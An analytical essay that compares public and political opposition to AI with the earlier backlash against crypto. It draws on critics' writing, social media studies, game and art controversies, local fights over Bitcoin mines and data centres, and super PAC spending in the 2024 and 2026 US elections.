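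The harm a technology does can be evidence that people find it useful. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator loses them because editors found its pictures good enough, or at least cheap enough. She has reason to oppose AI, but her loss is a poor reason to call it useless. Bitcoin's electricity use is not evidence of usefulness in the same way, because a mine uses as much electricity whether or not anyone benefits from it.

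The premises do support a more modest conclusion, that people should ignore the sales pitch and look at the product. This is much easier with a chatbot than it was with a cryptocurrency, because anyone can try a chatbot on a task they understand.

People who forecast AI's future from the crypto precedent have done badly so far. The technologist Ben Werdmuller wrote *AI is not a paradigm shift. But it could be useful* in 2023, when articles were celebrating the death of NFTs. He put AI at the top of the hype curve, called it an advanced version of autocomplete, and predicted that within a few years it would "come crashing down" before finding a modest role. The crash hasn't come yet, and the models now do far more than complete sentences. Widder and Hicks thought they could see the turning point in mid-2024, when Goldman Sachs and the venture capital firm Sequoia both asked where the revenue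 was. But in 2025, AI start-ups received 65.4% of the money in American venture deals (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026). A crash could still come, but it would be in prices, and Werdmuller himself expected the useful parts of AI to survive one.

### Critics who found uses for AI

Molly White, who became known for a website that catalogues crypto disasters, admits in *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* (April 2024) that she was quick to dismiss language models after some poor early results. After years of covering a field that was nearly all hype, she found it too easy to look at another mania and "assume it's all the same".

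White then spent more time with the tools. When she asked one to proofread her newsletter, it listed eight problems. Four were her own errors, and a fifth was a mistake in a passage she was quoting. ChatGPT wrote a short program to convert a file, which worked after she changed only the file's location. White concluded that AI was more broadly useful than blockchains but had "similarly monstrous costs", including electricity, underpaid data workers and lost jobs, and that the benefits didn't justify them. She accepts most of the argument from crypto but rejects its conclusion, though she still opposes much of what the AI industry does.

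Her account of what AI can do is out of date. She thought language models couldn't produce novel ideas, which is hard to defend after 2026's results in mathematics. Her comparison of AI's benefits and drawbacks would need redoing, though the drawbacks have grown too.

In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow (2023) asked what would be left after a crash. The dot-com bubble left cheap servers, optical cable and a generation of people who had learned to build websites. Crypto, in his view, left a few programmers trained in Rust, a secure language, along with "bad digital art and worse Austrian economics". He doubted that AI would do much better, because large models are expensive to run and he could think of no lucrative use that could tolerate errors. Hospitals, for example, would pay well but can't accept mistakes.

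Developers can test code before anyone relies on it, so a generative AI tool that is sometimes wrong can still save them time, and they have been willing to pay a lot for such tools. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) cites large reported revenues and measured gains in writing, customer support and other office work to distinguish AI from assets that rest on a story alone, but adds that neither is enough to justify every valuation.

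In *Cory Doctorow*, a 2026 interview with Lacy for the magazine Red Pepper, Doctorow called crypto, NFTs, the metaverse and AI a string of "imaginary bubbles". He also praised a human rights group that uses AI to help free wrongly convicted people, and looked forward to cheap chips and better free models once the bubble popped. These views are consistent if the first is about AI as an investment and the second is about AI as a tool. Much of the disagreement over whether AI is "like crypto" comes from confusing these two questions.

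Doctorow cares more about a third question, who controls the tool. He calls a worker who chooses to use a machine a "centaur", and one who has to assist the machine a "reverse centaur". He thinks investors are betting that bosses will buy software that lets them fire people, whether or not it can do the work. In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, a podcast presented by Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues (2026), he argued that the investment bubble and these new working arrangements matter more than what the technology can do.

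Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, also separates good products from bad ones. He told Fortune that office workers can already use generative AI to do research, analyse data and build software. He is most critical of systems said to predict what individuals will do. Employers, insurers and courts have used such systems in decisions about jobs, coverage and bail.

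Defenders of AI make a stronger version of this reply. In December 2024 the journalist Casey Newton, in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, divided critics into those who think AI is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is real and dangerous, and sided with the second group. Belshaw's *Anti-anti-AI sentiment* quotes Newton's main evidence, that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and millions pay for them. Popularity alone doesn't prove much, since millions of people also bought crypto. Most of them bought it to trade, however, whereas chatbot subscribers can't resell the months they have used.

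In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf replied that AI is real but the hype is manufactured. That seems a fair correction, because Newton's two camps leave little room for someone who thinks a product works but its maker is exaggerating. The more careful critics agree with Newton on tactics. Willison (2023) quotes the programmer Danilo Campos, who warned that critics who call AI useless lose credibility with anyone who has found a use for it, a risk that critics of NFTs hardly faced.

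### When accurate hype does harm

In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) argue that hype is harmful because it helps the industry entrench AI, and that debates over whether claims about AI are accurate miss this. By entrenchment they mean that power and money collect in a few companies, AI spreads quickly from one sector to another, and the public has no say in where it goes. They therefore think that teaching people more about AI won't solve the problem, and recommend "contestation", which means attacking the promoters' legitimacy and organising people to demand something different. Blix and Glimmer had earlier made a similar complaint, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, about critics who spend their time calling AI a con.

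One strength of this view is that it covers promises that come true because people treat them as requirements. If hospitals sign long contracts for software because they fear falling behind, they will soon depend on it, as its maker forecast, without anyone having asked the patients or nurses.

However, crypto is a problem for the theory. Its promoters had billions of dollars and constantly called it inevitable, yet few shops and hardly any hospitals came to depend on it. So hype isn't enough to entrench a technology. AI has spread faster partly because people find it useful. Explaining that requires asking how well AI works, a question Chowdhary and colleagues set aside.

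Whether entrenchment is bad also depends on how well the technology works. Electricity is about as entrenched as a technology can be, and most people wouldn't want to undo that, though they may want regulators to restrain the companies that supply it.

People who contest AI also need accurate information. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) finds that institutions often resist complaints by denying harm or obscuring who is responsible, so challengers have to document what a system does and who built it. Doing so requires much of the technical knowledge that Chowdhary and colleagues consider the wrong remedy. In *VET*, Morris (2026) sorts statements about AI by their position on whether it is good or bad, how well it works and where it is heading. Morris warns that exaggeration by any side, including "AI Denial", harms public understanding. For example, a campaigner who tells a hospital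 board that a system doesn't work will lose the argument if the doctors have found that it does.

The meaning of "hype" is also disputed. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) adopts a definition of hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". By that definition, a true forecast isn't hype, even if it helps a company gain power. People may still have good reason to oppose such a forecast, but if they call it hype, most listeners will think they mean it's false.

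### Who moved from crypto to AI

Money moved towards AI. Fortune (2022) reported that early-stage "Web3" companies, which build internet services on blockchains, raised about six times as much as early-stage AI companies in 2021. By early 2023, half of the traders in a JPMorgan survey named AI as the technology likely to influence trading most over the next three years, according to Roberts's *Crypto, A.I., and the future of trading* (2023). Axios' *AI is eating venture capital, or at least its dollars* (2025) put AI's share of venture money in the first half of 2025 at 53% worldwide and 64% in the United States.

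These totals don't show that the same investors switched from crypto to AI, because AI could have attracted new money while crypto's backers stayed in crypto. Crypto funding was also growing again, and AI was helping to attract it. Baker Botts' *Blockchain Investing Trends* reports that investors put $7.9 billion into crypto companies in 2025, 44% more than the year before, and that 40% of that money went to blockchain companies focused on AI.

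The move from crypto to AI is easier to trace through individual investors. Guy Oseary had backed both Yuga Labs, the maker of the Bored Apes, and the NFT marketplace OpenSea. In 2023, Fast Company Middle East cited him as an example of an investor moving on to the next hot thing. That spring, the investment firm he runs with the actor Ashton Kutcher announced an AI fund of about $240 million, with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay on why Bitcoin mattered in 2014 and one on how AI would save the world in 2023. Acheson, a crypto analyst who admired the first essay, found the second full of "cringe moments" and thought AI's promises sounded like what people used to say about blockchain. Silicon Valley investors were openly telling founders, "If you're in crypto, pivot to AI." Acheson welcomed this because she thought crypto would be healthier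 without them.

Leading figures and companies in AI also have direct links to crypto. Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded Worldcoin, which gives people crypto tokens after scanning their eyes. FTX's founder invested about $500 million in Anthropic before his exchange failed. The bankruptcy administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which helped repay FTX's customers. CoreWeave, now a large supplier of computing power for AI, began in 2017 by mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum on graphics chips. Its founders could move into AI because the same kind of chip also trains models.

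The overlap is much smaller among the people who built AI. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Google's DeepMind in 2010, before the first big crypto boom, and their founding researchers mostly came from universities and technology companies. Crypto people arrived later, as investors, suppliers and promoters. *Money Is Pouring Into AI. Skeptics Say It's a 'Grift Shift.'* (Celarier, 2023) gave this movement a name in August 2023. In *Beware of crypto grifters looking to crash the AI party*, Breitman (2023), who had co-founded a cryptocurrency, warned that hustlers were trying to attach crypto to the "shinier new thing". Her warning supports the claim that the promoters overlap, but she also treats AI as valuable enough to exploit.

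### Crypto in the tweets about AI

*Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) provides the best measurement of this overlap. The researchers collected more than five million English-language tweets that named ChatGPT, Midjourney or similar tools between January 2019 and March 2023. They removed false matches, such as tweets about aircraft co-pilots, and tweets from likely bots. They could check only the 127,547 accounts with more than five tweets each for bots. About a tenth of these looked automated, and those accounts had posted some 873,000 tweets. After the removals, about 3.1 million tweets from 1.1 million users remained.

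For a second collection, Miyazaki and colleagues took a random tenth of tweets from May 2020 to April 2023 and kept the roughly 856,000 with the hashtag #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence. They then used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same posts. It produced six groups, which they labelled business, AI models, data science, robotics, crypto, and art and NFTs.

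The art and NFT topic's share of #AI tweets rose sharply in early 2022, around the time new image generators appeared. The crypto topic's share did the same in late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Before ChatGPT, the most distinctive words in #AI tweets included "datascience" and "bigdata". Afterwards they included "memecoins" (coins based on jokes) and "binance" (a crypto exchange). By an automated measure of mood, #AI tweets also became noticeably more cheerful in early 2023, and nearly all of that change came from the crypto topic.

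Miyazaki and colleagues thought this odd, since the two technologies have little to do with each other, and compared it to "hashtag hijacking", in which people add a popular hashtag to a post to get it seen. The comparison is very plausible, because people who held AI-themed tokens had a good reason to tweet positively about AI. The Block's *AI crypto projects have potential but are 'overhyped,' say veteran crypto investors* reported that some of these tokens rose by up to 200% in early 2023.

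The study followed topics over time, so it can't show that accounts that promoted NFTs in 2021 were promoting AI in 2023. It also doesn't show that the public connected the two technologies. But someone who looked up #AI in those months would have found many people selling coins, and could understandably have linked AI to crypto.

### Players and game companies

Video game players encountered both technologies within about two years. They already resented publishers for selling extras inside games they had paid for, and many saw NFTs as another way to do this. In December 2021 the French publisher Ubisoft introduced NFTs of helmets and guns in one of its shooting games. Viewers overwhelmingly disliked the announcement video, and four months later the company stopped adding NFTs to the game. The developers of Stalker 2 announced NFTs the same month as Ubisoft and cancelled them within about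 two days. In early 2022 Team17, which publishes the Worms games, dropped its NFT plan after about a day.

In January 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the voice actor Troy Baker promoted Voiceverse, a company that planned to combine the two technologies by selling NFTs of AI-generated voices. The company soon admitted using output from a free AI voice project without credit, and Baker withdrew before the end of the month.

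Stores for computer games have treated the two technologies differently:

| Store | NFTs | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | Banned games that let players exchange NFTs or crypto, October 2021 | Rejected some games in 2023; since January 2024 has accepted most if the developer discloses AI content |
| Epic Games Store | Allowed | Allowed, with no label required |
| Itch.io | Called NFTs a scam, February 2022 | Since late 2024 has required a label on art and other materials sold to developers |

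Valve, which owns Steam, the largest of these stores, rejected AI games in 2023 because developers couldn't show that they had the rights to the material behind the AI's output. It relaxed this policy once it had a rule requiring developers to disclose their use of AI. In January 2026 it narrowed the rule to content that players see or hear, leaving out tools that only help developers work faster. It never relaxed its ban on NFTs. Gabe Newell, Valve's president, said that he didn't want to do business with many of the people active in crypto, and that about half of Steam's earlier bitcoin payments had been fraudulent. Valve also had a commercial reason to keep out a rival system, because it takes a cut when players trade items on its own marketplace.

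Players can still force companies to back down over AI. In December 2025, the publisher of the Postal games cancelled a new title within days of announcing it, after viewers said the trailer looked AI-generated. That month, the head of Larian, which made Baldur's Gate 3, mentioned that his artists used AI to explore early ideas. In January, after heavy criticism, he said they would stop using it for concept art. The Indie Game Awards took back two prizes from Clair Obscur: Expedition 33 because its developers had used some AI images during production, though they had replaced the images after release.

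These reversals look like those of 2022, but they have had much less effect on what companies do. In the Game Developers Conference's 2022 survey, about 70% of developers said their studios had no interest in NFTs, and only about 1% said their studios were using them. Most studios lost nothing by ending an NFT plan. By contrast, roughly a fifth of games released on Steam in the first half of 2025 disclosed AI content, and 36% of game workers in the conference's 2026 survey used generative AI in their own jobs.

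Those workers have become more hostile to generative AI as the tools have spread. The share who said it was bad for the industry rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. The games industry also laid off thousands of people in these years, which may explain some of the anger. American game performers struck for almost a year from July 2024, mainly to get control over digital copies of their voices and movements. Players had told publishers that NFTs added nothing to a game, whereas the performers assumed that AI copies would be good enough to use in one.

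Video game players who had already fought publishers over paid extras would probably have been suspicious of AI even without NFTs, though NFTs might have contributed to players' distrust.

### Artists, copying and income

Visual artists first faced large-scale copying through NFTs. People took pictures from artists' pages and sold tokens of them without the artists' permission. In January 2022 OpenSea said that more than 80% of the items made with its free tool were plagiarised, fake or spam. The art site DeviantArt scanned blockchains for stolen pictures and sent its members tens of thousands of warnings. Another site, ArtStation, had announced NFT sales in March 2021 and cancelled them within hours, after artists objected to the electricity NFTs used.

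DeviantArt launched an AI image generator in November 2022 and at first left members' work available for AI training unless they filled in a form. It reversed this default within about a day. The following month, ArtStation's members covered its front page with a "no AI" symbol because the site allowed AI-generated pictures. These artists had recently seen strangers profit from their work online, so it is more plausible here than almost anywhere else that distrust of NFTs carried over to AI.

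Still, artists' complaint about AI differs from their complaint about NFTs. Some artists made good money from NFTs, and an artist who found her picture stolen could ask the marketplace to remove the listing. The thief was selling her existing work, whereas an image generator competes with her for her next job and can imitate her style without reproducing any single picture.

In Miyazaki and colleagues' data, illustrators were by far the most negative about AI of 30 occupations. Their tweets were largely about copyright, and one called an image generator's training data "art theft". People in occupations more exposed to AI tended to be more positive about it. The correlation was 0.71 on one measure of exposure, but without illustrators it fell to 0.47 and was no longer statistically significant. So exposure alone didn't make people hostile in early 2023. Illustrators were unusual because companies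 had trained image generators on illustrators' work and were selling them to illustrators' customers.

The study also reports that illustrators became more positive about AI just after they first mentioned a generative tool. Miyazaki and colleagues see this as a hint that familiarity helps, but that seems optimistic. They tested each occupation separately, and three of the 30 tests passed the usual 5% threshold, where one or two would be expected to pass by chance.

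Some evidence supports the fears about income. When the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members in early 2024, 26% of the illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 37% said it had reduced the value of their work. Members who had lost work were probably more likely to answer, so the true shares may be lower. Widder and Hicks cite the illustrator Molly Crabapple, who expects demand for expensive human art to survive while editors use AI for cheaper jobs. An illustrator in that position has nothing to gain from a better image generator, because it would take more of her work.

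Artists disagree about the remedy. Several sued image-generator companies in January 2023, and in 2024 angry customers pushed Adobe, which makes Photoshop, to clarify when it would train AI on their work. Doctorow told Lacy that stronger copyright wouldn't help, because 40 years of expanding it had made media companies richer and artists poorer. He would rather artists bargain collectively, as Hollywood's unions have. That worked for people with an employer, but many illustrators are freelancers, and American competition law makes it risky for freelancers to set terms together.

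### How well online hostility represents the public

A few people write most of what appears on social media. The Pew Research Center found in 2021 that about a quarter of American adults used Twitter, and that the most active quarter of those users wrote 97% of the group's tweets. About 6% of American adults therefore wrote nearly all the tweets from that population. Diehl adds that platforms such as Bluesky and LinkedIn reward extreme statements because supporters share them and opponents argue with them. He expects many online communities to stay opposed to AI for that reason.

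Online opinion can also be more favorable than the public's. Miyazaki and colleagues found that tweets about generative AI up to March 2023 were mostly positive, and that people in most occupations tweeted more positively about it than about other subjects. Yet concern about AI jumped in Pew's surveys around the same time. The difference may have arisen because early users were showing off what they had made, while most people were only reading about AI in the news.

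In games, surveys probably overstate buyers' opposition to generative AI. The research firm Quantic Foundry surveyed players in late 2025 and found that 85% had a negative view of generative AI in games. But it recruits from people who have taken its online quiz about why they play, and they care about games much more than the average buyer does. During the same months, the shooter Arc Raiders sold millions of copies despite loud complaints about its AI-generated voices. Sales are also an imperfect measure of opinion, because a player can dislike the voices and still buy the game, and the figures don't show how many people refused to buy it because of them.

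By 2026, online communities were hostile to AI and national surveys showed public worry about it, but the reasons differed. Artists and game players wrote about stolen work, lazy products and particular companies, whereas Pew's respondents most often feared that AI would weaken human abilities and relationships, a concern few critics had raised about crypto.

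## Local opposition, lobbying and law

People who tell pollsters that AI worries them need not act on it, but those who live near planned data centres have sued, petitioned and voted, which required them to put their demands in writing. People living near Bitcoin mines did much the same a few years earlier. Both industries also spent heavily on elections, though crypto has so far got more for its money.

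### Bitcoin mines and their neighbours

A Bitcoin mine is a building or a row of shipping containers packed with computers that run day and night. The computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which most mines blow away with thousands of fans. So neighbours mostly complain about the noise and the electricity use.

One of the best-documented disputes over noise is near Granbury, Texas, where a 300-megawatt bitcoin mine opened beside a gas-fired power plant in 2022. Residents reported a constant roar, sleeplessness, headaches, vertigo and hearing loss. Nobody has proved that the mine caused these symptoms. Texas law presumes that noise is unreasonable only above 85 decibels, about as loud as a lawnmower, and counties have little power to set stricter limits. MARA, the company that took over the site in 2024, began replacing fans with liquid cooling and said it was complying with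 the law. A group of residents sued that October. Others tried to turn the area into a town that could pass its own noise rules, but voters rejected the idea in November 2025.

The best-known dispute over bills began in Plattsburgh, a small city in northern New York with a fixed allowance of very cheap hydroelectric power. Cryptocurrency miners moved in for the low prices, and in the cold winter of 2017–18 the city used more than its allowance. It bought the rest at market prices and spread the cost over everyone's bills. In March 2018 the city stopped approving new mines for 18 months. The economist Matteo Benetton and two colleagues later estimated that mining added more than $200 million a year to the electricity bills of households and small businesses in upstate New York.

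In November 2022, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that stopped New York from issuing new air permits, for two years, to fossil-fuel plants that powered cryptocurrency mines on site. Campaigners had been fighting Greenidge, a company that mined bitcoin at a former coal plant on Seneca Lake that had been converted to gas. They feared that miners would reopen other old power plants and stop the state from meeting its climate targets. The law didn't apply to mines that bought electricity from the grid, and it spared Greenidge, which had already applied to renew its permit.

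Hochul signed the law eleven days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, but the State Assembly had passed the bill in April, before TerraUSD collapsed, so crypto's scandals can't have prompted it. The complaints didn't depend on broken promises either, since a mine would be just as loud if bitcoin had succeeded as a currency. Doubts about crypto probably mattered because people have less reason to put up with a nuisance if they think it produces nothing useful.

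Some states sided with cryptocurrency miners. In 2023 Arkansas passed a law that kept local governments from singling out crypto mines for regulation. After a year of complaints about noise and foreign owners, the legislature gave local governments back some of their power to regulate the mines.

### Data centres on the ballot

AI data centres cause the same kinds of complaint on a larger scale. The federal Energy Information Administration estimated that crypto mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of American electricity in 2023. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put data centres' share at about 4.4% that year, and companies have built many more since.

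In July 2026 New York began a one-year pause on new data centres. Anna Kelles, who sponsored the 2022 cryptocurrency mining moratorium bill in the Assembly, had co-sponsored a bill early in 2026 to stop new data centres for at least three years. Experience in using permits to stop construction carried over from crypto here, but that is different from distrust of the people selling the technology.

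The largest test came on 3 November 2026, when voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. They sided against the industry in 40, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban on data centres into its city charter. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, voters removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it.

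Mahoney (2026) reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77% of voters overall rejected data centre development. That figure overstates national opposition because citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, and people only collect signatures where they expect support. Still, Ohio voted for Donald Trump by 11 points in 2024, and majorities this large would be hard to reach there without many Republicans.

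Voters mostly gave practical reasons. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. Mahoney traces much of the movement to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI. Those groups wanted cleaner air and a say in whether companies could build data centres near them at all.

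In Texas the complaint was partly about subsidies. The state exempts data centres from sales tax, which the research group Good Jobs First expects to cost about $3.3 billion. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, who said rural voters had noticed that the officials closing their schools were "also giving billions to data centers". Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt new data centres until Texas passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Abbott had already told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for them in September.

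Bitcoin mines never influenced elections as much as data centres have, partly because there were fewer of them and many were in remote places. By contrast, the states likely to restrict data centres account for about 45% of the capacity that companies plan to build in the United States, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate reported by Stanciuc.

### Mines that became data centres

Some AI data centres are former Bitcoin mines. A mine already has a large connection to the electricity grid, which an AI company might otherwise wait years for. Mining companies also had a good reason to switch after April 2024, when Bitcoin's rules halved the number of new coins that miners receive for each block, as they do about every four years.

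That June, Core Scientific, a miner recently out of bankruptcy, agreed to convert several sites for CoreWeave, an AI computing company that began by mining Ethereum. The first contracts ran for 12 years and were worth about $3.5 billion. Galaxy Digital is converting Helios, a large mine in West Texas, also for CoreWeave. TeraWulf, which mined bitcoin beside a closed coal plant on Lake Ontario, has leased out computing space there for AI. In November 2025, the miner IREN signed a $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft.

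A bitcoin miner can switch off within minutes when electricity runs short, and in Texas it earns credits for doing so. In August 2023 Riot Platforms earned $31.7 million in power credits, more than three times the value of the bitcoin it mined that month. AI companies usually want their computers running all the time, so converting a mine to AI may put more strain on the grid on the hottest afternoons. But people living nearby are much more likely to use a chatbot than to own bitcoin.

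Sites converted from crypto mining to AI would be a good test of why residents object, because the building and the neighbours stay the same while the use changes. If residents objected mainly because they thought crypto was useless, complaints should fall after conversion. If they object to noise and bills, complaints should change little, and if they object to AI itself, complaints should rise. Testing this would require surveying the same residents before and after conversion, which nobody seems to have done.

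### AI or the building next door

A rougher estimate from national polls suggests that many people who would oppose a local data centre don't feel negative about AI. An NBC News exit poll in November, which Stanciuc cites, found that 76% of voters would oppose a new data centre in their community. In NBC's poll of registered voters earlier in the year, 46% felt negative about AI. Even if everyone in that 46% opposed a local data centre, another 30% of voters, or about four in ten opponents, would oppose one without feeling negative about AI.

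The two polls surveyed different people months apart, and opinion of AI may have worsened in between. But negative feelings about AI would have had to rise by 30 points to explain the gap. Many people seem to oppose the construction but tolerate or even like the technology.

Residents of a town that bans data centres can still use chatbots that run in data centres elsewhere. Hinojosa's pause would end once Texas had passed the laws she wants, so she objects to the terms on which companies are introducing AI. Edgewater's ban has no such conditions, but the people who voted for it might object just as much to a cement works. Most of the complaints would also apply to a data centre that didn't run AI and only stored photographs and streamed television.

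AI is still relevant, however. Companies ran data centres for email and video for decades without facing 41 ballot measures in one day. The new ones are much bigger. One planned Texas site, intended mostly for Anthropic, would draw 6,400 megawatts, more than twenty times as much as the mine at Granbury. Opinion also seems to have worsened quickly. In September 2025 a poll for Heatmap, an energy news site, found that 44% of Americans would welcome a data centre nearby. NBC found far more opposition 14 months later. Some people who fear AI probably see zoning votes as the only chance they are likely to get to vote on it.

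### How crypto won over Congress

Local opposition can stop a building, but it takes legislators to set the rules for a whole industry. After FTX failed, crypto companies tried to influence Congress by funding Fairshake, a super PAC, which is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave most of the money.

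Crypto groups spent $130 million on the 2024 elections, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). About $40 million of it went towards defeating Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was one of crypto's main critics. The advertisements were mostly about subjects other than crypto. When Brown lost, Fairshake took credit, and Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that being "anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

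Brown might well have lost anyway. He finished less than four points behind in a state that Trump won by 11, so he did much better than his party. But the fear of being Fairshake's next target could sway a politician's vote on a crypto bill, even without proof that the group had beaten Brown.

The crypto industry got much of what it wanted in 2025. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its case against Coinbase in February, and in July Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first major federal law on crypto. The act lets approved companies issue stablecoins if they back each one with a dollar's worth of cash or safe, short-term assets, and requires them to publish their reserves every month. The Senate passed it by 68 votes to 30 and the House by 308 to 122, with 102 Democrats in favour.

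It is hard to tell how much of this resulted from Fairshake's spending. Trump had promised to help the industry and his family had crypto businesses, so a Republican government would probably have been friendly to it even without Fairshake. Democratic votes for the law are better evidence of Fairshake's influence, although a Democrat could also have supported the law because it imposed rules on companies that had few.

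In July 2025, the House passed the Clarity Act, a broader bill than the stablecoin law, to settle which regulator oversees which tokens. The Senate blocked it in September 2026 (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*), so by late 2026 most tokens other than stablecoins still had no comparable law.

The crypto industry did badly in its second big election. It spent more than $170 million in 2026, including $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. A Fairshake spokesman claimed that the group had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's money went to losers. A group that backs safe candidates in 80% of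 races and picks at random in the rest will win about 90% overall (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), so a win rate near 90% is very weak evidence of its power.

The defeats are weak evidence for White's view that voters are turning against the industry's money, because crypto groups spent $125.5 million to help Republicans and $45 million to help Democrats in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere. Primaries are a fairer test, since a national swing between the parties can't decide them. By White's figures, $30.8 million of the $48.5 million that crypto groups spent on competitive primaries backed winners. Their worst failure was in Illinois, where they spent about $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who won both the primary and the seat.

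Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January. Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026) quotes a Politico report that the crypto industry's lobbyists were trying to repair relations with the party and running into "a wall of resentment". The GENIUS Act is likely to survive because so many Democrats voted for it, but the Clarity Act will need support from a party whose candidates the industry had just spent tens of millions trying to defeat.

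### AI companies try the same plan

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, copied Fairshake closely. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million and has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm also funds Fairshake, gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is also among its biggest donors. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, was already Fairshake's spokesman. The network supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws.

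Unlike the crypto industry, the AI industry funded both sides of the debate over safeguards. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats.

| | Crypto in 2024 | Crypto in 2026 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
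| Super PAC spending | $130 million | More than $170 million | $79 million |
| Most expensive contest | About $40 million against Sherrod Brown, who lost | $64 million against Brown, who won | About $23 million for and against Alex Bores, who lost |
| Main aim in Congress | Rules written for crypto | The Clarity Act | One side: national rules that override state laws. The other: stronger safeguards |
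| Result by late 2026 | GENIUS Act, July 2025 | Senate blocked the bill | Neither side has got its law |

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He came second. The result looks like that of the Brown race in 2024, except that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". As the losing candidate, he had reason to say so, but the publicity was probably unwelcome to an industry that wants voters to ignore AI.

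Leading the Future then became cautious. The Intercept's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) examined spending up to late October. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), it found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future had also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

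That November, the network's candidate lost the close race on which it had spent the most. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million to help Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". In North Carolina, the network had spent $509,000 supporting Laurie Buckhout in a Republican House primary, which she won before losing the general election (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Most of the network's other general-election money went to candidates in safe seats, so their victories are weak evidence that the spending worked.

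The Democratic swing also weakens these results as evidence of a backlash. Most Republicans in close races lost, whichever AI network had backed them. In Colorado, the Democrat Manny Rutinel beat a sitting Republican whom Public First had spent $600,000 opposing, but Rutinel also benefited from the swing. The nickname in South Carolina is perhaps better evidence of a backlash than the result there, because Andrews thought voters would hear "data center" as an insult. By contrast, few candidates in 2024 seem to have tried attacking an opponent over stablecoins.

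Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election.

### How much voters care

The public distrusts both crypto and AI, so distrust alone can't explain why crypto has done better in Congress. *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas* (Doherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Politico Poll of April 2026 found broad scepticism about both industries, and that voters didn't fully support what the industries' super PACs wanted. Most Americans also had little confidence in crypto's safety in 2024, yet Congress passed the GENIUS Act the next year.

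The difference may lie in how many people vote on the issue. Suppose that 60% of voters dislike an industry and 20% like it. If one person in a hundred in each group votes on the issue, a politician who helps the industry loses 0.6% of the vote and gains 0.2%, a net loss of 0.4% that millions of dollars in advertising could easily make up for. If one in ten does, the net loss is 4%, more than Brown's margin of defeat in 2024. A politician can therefore safely side with an unpopular industry as long as few people vote on the issue.

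Few people seem to have cared much about crypto. In Pew's surveys, about a fifth of adults had heard a lot about it in early 2024, while 47% had heard a lot about AI in 2025.

In July 2025, Congress treated cryptocurrency and AI very differently. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 18 July the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, became law. Dislike of AI wasn't the only reason the ban failed, since concerns about states' rights and children's safety also contributed, but almost no senator wanted to be seen supporting the ban.

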